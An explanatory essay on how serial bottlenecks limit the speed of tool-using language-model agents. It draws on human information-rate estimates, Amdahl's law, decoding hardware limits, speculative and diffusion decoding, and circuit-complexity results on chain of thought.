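# Serial bottlenecks in language-model agents that use tools

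## The human limit, the agent's loop and the claimed advantage

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by running a language model in a loop. The model writes text, including requests to run tools, which are ordinary programs such as search engines or compilers. Another program, called the harness, runs the requested tool and returns its output to the model, which then continues. Such agents write software, search the web and run experiments. Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and most models produce their output one token at a time.

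People use the same tools as language-model agents, but slowly. A programmer reads an error message, thinks, types a command and reads again. Several writers on artificial intelligence have concluded that a machine without this slowness would get far more out of the same compilers and search engines. But both people and agents face serial bottlenecks, which are steps that all later work must wait for and that extra workers or processors do not shorten. The size of the machine's advantage depends on these bottlenecks.

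### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, whether a person is typing, playing a video game or memorising cards. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, roughly a hundred million times as much. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and each eye has 6 million of them.

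A bit is a measure of choice. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and ten bits settle a question with 1,024. An advanced typist who copies a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, and at five characters a word that makes ten keystrokes a second. It would be a mistake to credit each keystroke with a free choice among all the keys, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The real uncertainty is about one bit per character, which gives:

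2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters. Meister gave a simpler version of the calculation in an interview with The Transmitter. In the next second, a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters, and picking one of them takes about ten bits.

Only differences that matter to the task count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, uses the same example. Pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not, so the extra force adds nothing to the rate. The information is I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) is the uncertainty about the person's next action and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so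 far. For a typist who makes no errors, H(A|C) is zero.

Estimates for other activities range from about 5 to 50 bits a second. The record holder for binary digits memorised them at about 5, the 2018 record holder for a shuffled deck of cards memorised it at about 18, and top Tetris players reach about 7. The estimates are 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, though Zheng and Meister note that the speech figure does not account for much of the redundancy in language.

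Slow hands do not explain the human limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it without looking. One record holder spent about 5.5 seconds of a 12.78-second attempt studying the cube. The arrangement contains 65 bits of information, so perception alone ran at about 12 bits a second. If the hands were the bottleneck, studying the cube should have taken a far smaller share of the time. Jiang concludes that implants with more electrodes can shorten the path from an intention to an action, but the next intention may not form any sooner.

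This central stage also appears to handle one thing at a time. When two tasks compete, people respond to the second only after a delay called the psychological refractory period. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one by one. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits a second each, and that almost nothing is known about why they cannot.

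Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object in a *Nature Neuroscience* Comment that the figure fits deliberate thought but leaves out movements people control unconsciously. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the two critics believe this unconscious control occupies most neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei had earlier told The New York Times (2024) that he found the case "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, so the dispute matters little for a programmer at a keyboard.

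The number is still a rough estimate. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts cognitive control, the selection and prioritising of what reaches the conscious mind, at only 3 to 4 bits a second. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) finds that the rate rises with the difficulty of the task, which is evidence against a fixed human limit. Whether the true figure is 4 or 40 matters little in a comparison with machines that may be thousands of times faster.

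### The argument for a large advantage

Zheng and Meister treat machines as the exception to their rule. In tournaments of StarCraft, a fast strategy game, programs may play against people only at an artificially reduced rate of actions, and the two neuroscientists expect roads to be rebuilt one day for machines with "cognition at kilobits/s". They measured no machine, however. The forecast rests on the doubling of computing power every two years, and a game that registers each command at once is about the friendliest setting a fast player could have. Xie and Alanwar put the contrast more flatly: "A machine has no such limit." Together with the ordinary usefulness of tools, this yields an argument:

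1. Tools multiply what a mind can do.
2. People steer their tools through a slow channel that carries one decision at a time.
3. Agents have no such channel.
4. Agents therefore gain much more than people do from the same tools.

Parts of this argument are older than language-model agents. In *Superintelligence*, a 2009 reply to a magazine's question about what will change everything, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation, since every invention has had to pass through a human intellect. His 2014 book of the same name is the standard reference for speed superintelligence, which the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.

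Sotala (2012) made a fuller case in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. A mind that ran only 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than an extra month of thinking every year. It could also be copied for the price of the hardware, whereas a person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work. But Sotala noted that computing power has lately grown by adding parallel processors, so a mind whose thinking does not divide up well could have vastly more computing power and think only modestly faster. This is a problem for Zheng and Meister's appeal to the doubling of computing power. Sotala also acknowledged that even a runaway cycle of fast minds designing faster computers would last only until it hit a bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers.

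The boldest estimate of raw speed is by the essayist Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, from 2025. It starts from a demonstration on chips made by the company Cerebras, in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 1,500 tokens a second and finished its task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ways to go lower:

- programming languages designed for models to write in;
- shorter written reasoning, or reasoning that never becomes text;
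- smaller models trained to imitate larger ones;
- chips with a model's weights wired into the circuits.

Gwern would not be surprised if combining everything cut the 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. This is an informed guess, since nobody has combined everything, and Gwern doubts that anyone would often need such speed. The essay describes a program being written and run before a network ping, a brief test message to another computer, has come back. But an agent that needs anything from the other computer would still have to wait for the ping to return.

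By the typist's yardstick, the model in the Cerebras demonstration already works at kilobits a second. A token holds roughly four characters of English, so 1,500 tokens are about 6,000 characters, or 6,000 bits at one bit each. That is 600 times the typist. The comparison is too generous to the model, because an agent may write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning, its chain of thought, before it changes a single character in a file. Under Zheng and Meister's rule only what alters the outcome counts. (Most human programmers fall well short of 10 bits a second on the same test, since they spend much of the day not typing.)

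The blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016) contains an early version of the contrast between human and machine minds. Computers, unlike people, can pass on their results about as fast as they compute them. The post took this as a reason to doubt superintelligence, because if human emotional intelligence grew out of limited communication, a machine without that limit might be unable to reproduce it.

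A more practical difficulty is that good tools need little human input. A dozen typed characters can start a simulation that runs for an hour. At 10 bits a second, typing them takes a person a little over one second, so an agent that issued the same command instantly would finish only about a second sooner. The slow human channel causes more delay when a job consists of many small decisions with short tool runs between them, which is often how software bugs are fixed.

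### A bug fix, turn by turn

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 100 euros or more, and a customer complains about being charged for delivery on an order of exactly 100 euros. A developer passes the complaint to an agent.

The harness sends the model the complaint, some instructions and a list of tools. The model first reads this input, processing many tokens at once, in a step engineers call prefill. It then produces output in a step called decoding, which most models do one token at a time. The output here is a sentence or two of reasoning followed by a tool call, a structured request for a program outside the model to carry out. In this call, the model requests a search of the shop's code for the words "free delivery". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text. This completes one turn, which consists of a single model response, the tool calls in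 it and their results.

On the second turn the model requests the file that the search found. On the third, its input includes the faulty line, which checks whether the total is greater than 100. The model changes this to "greater than or equal to" and starts the test suite, a set of small programs that check the shop's behaviour. One test fails because an earlier programmer wrote the wrong rule into the test as well. On the fourth turn the model corrects the test and runs the suite again, and on the fifth it reports that everything passes.

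Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the text in its input, which grows with every turn. That text cannot exceed the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

The total time for a job of n turns is a sum:

T = (R₁ + G₁ + W₁) + (R₂ + G₂ + W₂) + … + (Rₙ + Gₙ + Wₙ)

R is the time the model spends reading new input in a turn. G is the time it spends generating, which equals the number of tokens it writes divided by its decoding speed. W is the time it waits for tools, or for the slowest tool when a turn starts several at once. In the delivery bug example, suppose that each turn takes 1 second of reading and 6 of generating, that the search and opening the file take half a second each, and that each of the two test runs takes 42 seconds. Five turns then take 5 seconds of reading, 30 of generating and 85 of waiting, for a total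 of two minutes. Doubling the decoding speed would save 15 seconds, and the task would still take 90 seconds if generation were instant.

Those two minutes are the job's latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time, and either can change without the other. A company that runs ten agents on ten unrelated bugs gets ten fixes instead of one in two minutes, but each fix still takes two minutes.

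Putting more agents on the delivery bug itself would help very little. The model cannot open the right file until the search has found it, and it has no reason to correct the old test until that test fails. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before. It sets the shortest possible elapsed time, and here it includes nearly the whole job. If the search had found three suspicious files, the harness could have opened them all at once, and the two extra files would have added almost no waiting time.

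### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a point about machines with many processors that applies just as well to fast minds. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel on n processors and the rest cannot, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

The formula, which Sotala quotes in this form, holds for any job in which one part becomes n times faster and the rest takes as long as before. However large n becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − f).

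Suppose a hypothetical job takes a person 60 minutes, with 54 spent thinking and typing and 6 spent waiting for programs to finish. An agent that thinks and types 50 times as fast would do that part in 1.08 minutes but would still wait 6 minutes for the same programs. It would finish in about 7.1 minutes, about 8.5 times as fast as the person. Even if thinking and typing took no time, the 6-minute wait would keep the agent from being more than 10 times as fast.

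| Speed of thinking and typing | Elapsed time | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the person | 60 min | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 33 min | 1.8 |
| 10 times faster | 11.4 min | 5.3 |
| 50 times faster | 7.1 min | 8.5 |
| 500 times faster | 6.1 min | 9.8 |
| Unlimited | 6 min | 10 |

Waiting for programs takes up a tenth of the person's hour, which is little enough to ignore, but 85% of the agent's 7.1 minutes. Making the agent think another ten times faster would therefore save only about one minute, while making the programs run twice as fast would save three and raise the agent's speedup over the person from 8.5 times to almost 15.

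The example assumes that the agent takes the same route as the person, but it may not. An agent that tried more guesses and ran the programs three times as often would wait 18 minutes for them, finish in about 19, and be only 3 times faster than the person. An agent that started some of the programs earlier, or ran them at the same time, would be faster than the table shows. Errors also matter, because an agent that delivers a wrong fix in 7 minutes hasn't finished the job.

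John Gustafson gave a well-known reply to Amdahl in 1988, which Sotala also reports. In practice, people who get more processors give their programs more data, which mostly enlarges the parallel part and leaves the serial part about the same. The added computing power then lets them do a larger or more detailed piece of work in the same time. For agents, this means fixing more bugs or trying more candidate fixes for each bug. Ten agents working on ten separate jobs like the one above would finish them all in 7.1 minutes, against ten hours for one person, which is an 85-fold gain in throughput. A factor of ten in that gain comes from the number of workers, though, and ten programmers would provide the same factor. The agents' advantage there is that adding an eleventh costs only the hardware to run it.

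## Generating text one token at a time

In the delivery bug example, the model spent 30 of the 120 seconds generating text. Faster chips may not easily shorten this part, because much of a chip's computing power goes unused while a model writes. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they choose each token based on all the tokens before it, including the ones they have just written.

At each step the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole output of T tokens is a product:

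P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁ | input) × P(x₂ | input, x₁) × … × P(x_T | input, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The last factor depends on every token before x_T, so the model cannot compute it until those tokens exist. Suppose the model has written "the test" and gives "fails" a probability of 60% and "passes" 30%. After "fails" it will probably look for a cause, and after "passes" it will probably write its report. Until it picks a word, it has no definite text to continue. An output of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps, and latency grows in proportion to length, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Optimus* (2026). Prefill avoids this problem because every input token already exists.

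### One decoding step

A single step of decoding goes like this:

1. The chip loads the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, from its main memory.
2. It combines them, layer after layer, with the numbers that represent the latest token, and uses stored results for the earlier tokens.
3. The software picks a token from the resulting probabilities, either the likeliest one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.
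4. The software appends this token to the text, and the next step begins.

The next step has to load the same weights again, because the fast memory beside a typical chip's arithmetic units is far too small to hold them. Loading takes much longer than calculating. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) considers a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The chip's arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000 tokens a second, but its main memory can deliver the weights only about 145 times a second. Wei and colleagues found that an A100 running a similar model for very few users left more than 99% of its computing capacity idle.

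This gives a simple ceiling on the speed at which one user receives text:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The ceiling is roughly right for phones. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each for a total of 4 gigabytes, on a phone whose memory delivers 77 gigabytes a second. Dividing 77 by 4 gives a ceiling of about 19 tokens a second, which is within the range that current flagship phones reach.

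Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Only these active parameters count towards the ceiling when the model serves a single user. Consider a model with 49 billion active parameters at one byte each, on a chip with a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. That is the bandwidth of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, which joins two dies; Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, model one such die at 4 terabytes a second. The ceiling is then:

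8,000 GB/s ÷ 49 GB/token ≈ 163 tokens/s

The chip must also read the stored results for earlier tokens, which grow with the length of the text, so the actual maximum speed is a little lower.

Real systems can fall far below the ceiling. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving a single user on each of four Nvidia chips. The slowest chip, the L4, reached about 81% of its ceiling with one of the models. The H100, whose memory is 11 times as fast, reached only 27%, taking 14.83 milliseconds a token although reading the memory should have taken 3.93. Each step consists of many small operations, and the main processor needs time to launch each one. When Chen had the H100 replay the whole sequence from a single command, it ran 1.26 times as fast but still reached only about a third of its ceiling. The same change made the L4 1.03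 times as fast.

Storing each weight in fewer bits raises the maximum decoding speed, though software may not achieve the full gain. On the L4, going from 16 bits to 4 should have made decoding up to four times as fast. Decoding was 1.4 times as fast with one common software package and 3.6 times as fast with another.

### More chips, more users

Several chips can each hold a share of the weights and read their shares at the same time, so the ceiling rises with their combined bandwidth. But each chip then has only part of each layer's result, and the chips must exchange these parts before the next layer can start. Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia Research, calculated how fast Llama-405B, a model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, could run for a single user:

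| Chips | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| 8 | 86 |
| 32 | 290 |
| 128 | 776 |

Increasing the number of chips sixteenfold, from 8 to 128, makes generation nine times as fast. If only reading memory took time, 128 chips would generate about 1,380 tokens a second. The actual speed is lower because the chips spend over two fifths of each step waiting for one another.

Even this calculation assumes very good engineering, because it allows only 1.5 microseconds for each exchange among a large group of chips. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a base delay of 30 microseconds for the same kind of exchange on a machine with H100 chips, even for a single byte of data. Llama-405B has 126 layers, and Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges in each, or 378 per token. At 30 microseconds each, the exchanges alone would take 11 milliseconds per token and limit the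 model to fewer than 90 tokens a second, however many chips shared the reading.

Epoch AI concludes that these delays, more than the volume of data sent between chips, explain why providers do not serve models much faster. As a rough rule, generation speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth and falls with the square root of the number of parameters. Memory eight times as fast would then only double generation speed, much less than the simple ceiling suggests, because the ceiling leaves out communication.

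A provider with many customers can use the idle arithmetic units through batching, in which a chip, after loading the weights, computes the next token for dozens of users at once. Wei and colleagues found that adding users to a lightly loaded A100 raised total output almost in proportion and barely slowed anyone down. The chip approached its limit only at about 512 simultaneous requests.

Once enough users share the chips, each user loses speed, because the arithmetic units fill up and the chips have to read a separate store of earlier results for every user. Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 chips running Llama-405B can generate 776 tokens a second for a single user. If the chips serve as many users as their memory allows, they can generate 337,000 tokens a second in total, but each user gets only 28. A provider earns far more by serving many users at once, so an agent's speed depends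 partly on how much its owner will pay to share the chips with fewer people.

### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle when a model serves a single user. A small, fast model, or an extra module attached to the large one, drafts the next few tokens. The large model then reads the whole draft in one pass, as it would read part of its input, and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. It accepts the draft up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with its own and discards the rest. *SchemaFill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this leaves the output unchanged when the large model always picks the most likely token. If the model picks at random, a modified rule preserves the probabilities.

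The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If each drafted token has an independent chance a of being accepted, and the draft is k tokens long, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a) tokens

With a = 0.8, a draft of four tokens yields 3.4 per pass and a draft of eight yields 4.3. Even an endless draft would yield only 5, because a mistake eventually invalidates everything after it. Drafting also takes time. Epoch AI puts the practical gain for large models at up to a doubling of speed, with no added cost or loss of quality. (Speculative tool execution makes a similar bet on whole tool calls and saves waiting time instead of writing time.)

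### Writing a block at once

Text diffusion models do not generate tokens in strict left-to-right order. Such a model predicts all the positions in a block of, say, 32 at once, keeps the tokens predicted with high confidence, and refines the others in further passes, so several tokens can become final in one pass. This does not by itself shorten every chain of reasoning, since some computations need steps in sequence.

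Wei and colleagues compared a diffusion model that used 32-token blocks with an autoregressive model of similar size on an A100. The diffusion model computed 32 tokens in each pass but kept only 3.8 on average. With up to 16 simultaneous requests, this waste hardly mattered because the arithmetic units would otherwise have been idle, and the diffusion model produced up to 3.2 times as much text as the autoregressive model. With many more requests, the arithmetic units were fully occupied, and the autoregressive model produced up to 6.2 times as much text as the diffusion model. Their system, Optimus, adjusts how much of a block it processes according to demand, and it produced on average 2.1 times as much text as ordinary decoding.

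Diffusion therefore suits a customer who wants one fast answer better than a provider with a queue of requests. Commercial diffusion models are fast, though probably slower than their makers claim. AI := Driven (2026), a site that tracks model releases, reports that the company Inception claims 1,009 tokens a second for its diffusion model Mercury 2, while an independent measurement was about 655.

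### Filling in a tool call

Tool calls offer another opportunity to speed up generation, because they follow a set format. A call to a search tool might consist of the tool's name, the search terms, a folder and a maximum number of results, surrounded by brackets, quotation marks and labels. The harness cannot start the tool until the call is complete, so streaming the text, which makes a chatbot feel faster, does not speed up an agent.

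Shi, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleTool*, trained models to write the tool's name and up to six arguments as separate streams that run side by side. A single marker at the start of each stream replaces the predictable brackets and labels. If reading the input takes T_p, each token takes T_d and the streams contain N₁, N₂ and so on tokens, the time for the call changes from

T_p + N × T_d to about T_p + max(N₁, N₂, …) × T_d

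where N is the length of the ordinary call, brackets and labels included. The longest argument now sets the time. Calls came out three to six times as fast, and 9.6 times in the best case, with slightly better average accuracy. All the models were small, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The method assumes that one argument rarely depends on another. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model that had no special training for parallel writing. They gave it the correct layout of each call and had it fill in every value without seeing the others. The share of responses that differed from what the model would have written in order was 3% after the first value and 49.5% after eight. A different value may still be correct, and the test did not check whether the calls would have worked. But an agent that searches one folder for a file described in another call could easily make a mistake.

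SchemaFill keeps the parallel drafting and adds the safeguard from speculative decoding. It drafts later values early, then has the large model check them in order before accepting them. The best result was 4.05 times the speed of ordinary decoding, but that speedup applies only to the text of the calls. If an agent writes 300 tokens of reasoning and then a 60-token call, generating the call four times as fast saves the time of 45 tokens out of 360, which makes generating the whole turn only about 14% faster.

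### Faster chips and current speeds

Hardware designers can also raise this ceiling by keeping the weights in fast memory on the chip itself. Davies and colleagues model such a chip with a bandwidth of 117 terabytes a second, almost 30 times that of their standard die, but it holds only 512 megabytes. Storing the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte each would take about 137 of these chips. Cerebras, whose demonstration at 1,500 tokens a second Gwern used as a starting point, makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, which hold more and keep communication distances short. According to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*, OpenAI has offered a version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on Cerebras hardware at 1,000 tokens a second.

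Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told the company's GTC conference in March 2026 that he could see "relatively big models" running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second (Computer Weekly, 2026). He said most of the delay at high speed comes from communication. Nvidia is experimenting with simpler routers that carry half as much data but pass it on in under 50 nanoseconds.

He starts with the routers because exchanges between chips can take too long. At 10,000 tokens a second, a model has 100 microseconds for each token. The 378 exchanges of Llama-405B would take 567 microseconds at 1.5 microseconds each. At 50 nanoseconds each, they would take only about 19 microseconds, but this assumes that each exchange crosses a single router, and among dozens of chips it would probably cross several. The memory would also have to be fast enough. Reading 49 gigabytes in 100 microseconds takes the full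 bandwidth of more than 60 Blackwell GPUs and leaves no time for anything else.

Davies and colleagues are less optimistic than Dally, their chief scientist. They find that hardware designs can reach 2,000 tokens a second for one user, but that 10,000 requires smaller models, shorter contexts or algorithms that produce more tokens in parallel. Both can be right if "relatively big" means much smaller than the largest models. Dally's figure is a forecast for hardware that Nvidia is still developing, and nobody has yet measured a frontier model running at that speed.

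The strongest models in ordinary use are much slower. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second at its highest reasoning setting, and its later reading was 45. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to the news report *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Customers can pay for faster generation. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, which would bring Opus 5 to about 130 tokens a second. When Anthropic introduced the setting for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal price, according to Simon Willison's *Claude* (2026). For Claude Opus 5.5, it charges $40 per million. The setting does little to shorten the wait before the first token. In the delivery bug example, a 2.5-fold speedup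 would cut generation from 30 seconds to 12 and the whole job from 120 seconds to 102.

### Tokens in human units

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post by the AI researcher Ege Erdil from when the H100 was Nvidia's newest chip, explains why clock speed is a misleading measure of how fast an AI thinks. Claims that machines think millions of times faster than people often compare a modern chip's clock, which ticks about a billion times a second, with the brain's synapses, which typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. But a single tick doesn't complete anything like a thought. An A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds, or thousands of ticks, for even the smallest matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to use the chip well. A large language model might chain 200 of these larger multiplications to produce one token, which takes 20 milliseconds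 and allows 50 tokens a second.

Providers have since passed 50 tokens a second, and Erdil's figures allow for higher speeds. If all 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model would write about 1,100 tokens a second, still nearly a million times slower than the processor's clock. One estimate in the discussion under the post equates 50 tokens a second with roughly 20 words a second, which is about 20 times as fast as a quick typist. Computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do, so a machine's advantage in one task is a poor guide to its advantage in another.

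One commenter objected that hardware with a separate multiplier circuit for every weight could recover most of the clock's speed, and might run a network about a million times as fast as a brain. The commenter estimated that this would take more than 2,000 times as much hardware as GPT-4 was rumoured to use. The reply was that later layers would still have to wait for earlier ones, and that signals take time to cross so much silicon. The commenter also conceded that slower, shared systems would earn more from the same chips.

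Bits allow a closer comparison with the human figure of about 10 a second. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to measure how much information people convey in conversation. The information in a word w is its surprise in context C:

−log₂ P(w | C)

A word that the model gives a probability of one in sixteen, for example, carries four bits. The word "protein" is rare in general but fairly predictable after "eat more fish, which provides healthy". Bergey and DeDeo applied the measure to 54,958 uninterrupted twelve-word stretches of recorded English conversation and found an average of 4.04 bits a word, or 13.21 bits a second. The older figure of 39 bits a second for speech is higher mainly because it took little account of context.

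This is an estimate for ordinary talk, not an upper limit for speech, and the rate varied widely between stretches. It may be slightly too high, because a human listener can see the speaker's gestures and may predict the next word better than the model did. Still, it is close to the figure for typing, although the two methods are quite different.

The same measure, applied to an agent's output, depends on what the observer knows. If a model always picks its most likely token, an observer with a copy of the model and its input could predict everything it writes, so the output would give that observer no information. A fair comparison with the typist needs an observer who knows the task and the text so far but has no copy of the model, since no observer has a copy of the typist.

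A simple assumption is that each token carries one bit for such an observer. At 100 tokens a second, which is faster than the standard speeds above but within reach of fast modes, an agent then emits 100 bits a second, about ten times the human rate. One bit per token may be too low. If a token is about three quarters of a word, English as unpredictable as the recorded conversations would carry about 3 bits per token, and English at the typist's one bit per character would carry about 4. But much of an agent's output is more predictable than conversation. Shi and colleagues note that brackets and other structural tokens in tool calls carry almost no information. At 1 to 4 bits per token, the agent's rate is 10 to 40 times the typist's.

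| Output speed | Tokens per second | Bits per second at 1 bit per token | Multiple of 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 53 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode at best | 132 | 132 | 13 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex version on Cerebras | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Dally's forecast, lower end | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

At 4 bits per token, the last two columns would be four times as large. Even then, a machine would be a few thousand times as fast as a person under Dally's forecast, and today's leading models at standard speed would be about 20 times as fast.

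These figures treat every token as an action, although much of an agent's output is chain of thought. If one token in ten ends up in a tool call, an edit or an answer, an agent that writes 100 tokens a second spends only 10 of them on actions. At one bit per token, that is 10 bits a second, which is no faster than the typist but faster than most programmers at work.

How much a model writes before it acts matters as much as how fast it writes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task on its main set of tests, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score. At 54 tokens a second, 27,000 tokens take more than eight minutes. Writing 78,000 tokens in the same time would require about 156 tokens a second, nearly three times the speed.

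## Reasoning that cannot be done in parallel

A model that writes 27,000 tokens before it answers would finish sooner if ten copies could split the work. Whether they can depends on how many steps must be done in order, which varies with the problem. Faster chips shorten each step but don't reduce the number of steps that must be done in order.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, the printed numbers settle many of the blanks directly, so several people could fill them in at the same time. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so a second person has little to do until the first has finished. A stack of easy puzzles (a wide problem) may take as much work in total as one hard puzzle (a deep problem), but extra people speed up only the stack.

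### Depth and width

Computer scientists make this distinction precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. One kind of gate outputs a 1 if all its inputs are 1, and another outputs a 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so depth corresponds to time and size to the amount of hardware.

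The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, for example as n² or n³ for an input of length n. A larger class, TC, also lets the depth grow, but only as fast as some power of the logarithm of n. When n is a million, the logarithm is about 20 and its square is about 400. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it belongs to TC and inherently serial if it does not.

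The limit on size matters because a circuit can often be shallower if it uses an enormous number of gates. Suppose someone shuffles five cards 1,000 times, each time in one of the 120 possible ways, and wants to know the final order. Combining the shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. Nobody knows how to keep the depth fixed as the number of shuffles grows without using something like a table of every possible sequence, which for 1,000 shuffles would have 120¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

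### What chain of thought adds

Most large language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of an input together, one layer at a time. A model with 96 layers uses all 96 whether it reads ten tokens or 100,000; a longer input only makes each layer wider. A fixed number of gate levels can do one layer's arithmetic at limited precision, so a single pass through a transformer stays within TC0. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024), by David Chiang, extends this result to numbers far more precise than practical models use.

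Chain of thought gets around the limit by feeding the model's outputs back in as inputs. Once the model has written a token, the next pass can use it from the first layer. In the card problem, the model can write down the order after each shuffle and work from that. This dependence on earlier tokens makes decoding slow, but it also lets the model do more steps of computation in sequence. Liu and colleagues calculate that a 96-layer model needs 96 consecutive steps to process 32,768 existing tokens, but 3,145,728 to generate the same number.

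The gain depends on how much the model writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, collects results for several idealised kinds of transformer:

| Reasoning steps written for an input of length n | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | TC0 |
| About log n | Still TC0 |
| About n | At most those a computer can solve in about n² steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those a computer can solve in polynomial time |

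William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved some of the earlier results in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and concluded that many sequential problems may require a number of written steps proportional to the input's length. They studied what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which training may not find.

### The hypothesis and its limits

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning, decision-making and simulation, requires more steps in sequence as well as parallel computation. The hypothesis assumes that some problems a computer can solve in polynomial time have no efficient parallel solution (formally, that TC is smaller than P). Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

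Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern worst cases. A parallel method may solve most instances in practice, and an approximate parallel answer may be good enough. For example, a model that has seen hundreds of similar bugs may immediately identify a cause that would otherwise take a long chain of deductions to find. They also note that researchers still need to measure how serial real tasks are.

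The definition is also coarse, because it rules out only enormous speedups, such as cutting a million steps to a few hundred. Enough processors might still solve a problem outside TC ten times as fast, which would matter a great deal to someone waiting for an agent.

The repeated passes of text diffusion models might seem to offer another source of depth. Liu and colleagues prove that extra passes add very little. If a diffusion model built on a TC0 network can solve a problem with high probability, then the problem is itself in TC0, even if the model takes infinitely many steps. The proof goes roughly like this:

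1. The error of a well-trained diffusion model shrinks roughly in proportion to d/T, where T is the number of refinement steps and d measures how many independent ways the answer can vary.
2. If d stays the same as problems get larger, some fixed T gives the right answer more than half the time.
3. A fixed number of passes, each of fixed depth, still has a fixed depth.
4. A majority vote over many copies removes the randomness and adds only a fixed amount of depth.

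The theorem does not apply if the model is poorly trained or if d grows with the problem. The second exception matters for agents because a harder problem may need a longer chain of thought, which can vary in more ways. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that a diffusion version of Google's Gemma model writes chains of thought much like those of ordinary models. Such a model may get its depth from the reasoning it writes, but spending longer refining a short answer won't replace that reasoning.

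### Longer reasoning or more attempts

Agents need more tokens to solve tasks that take people longer, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, which plots the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. Several experiments compare using tokens for one long line of reasoning with using them for many short ones.

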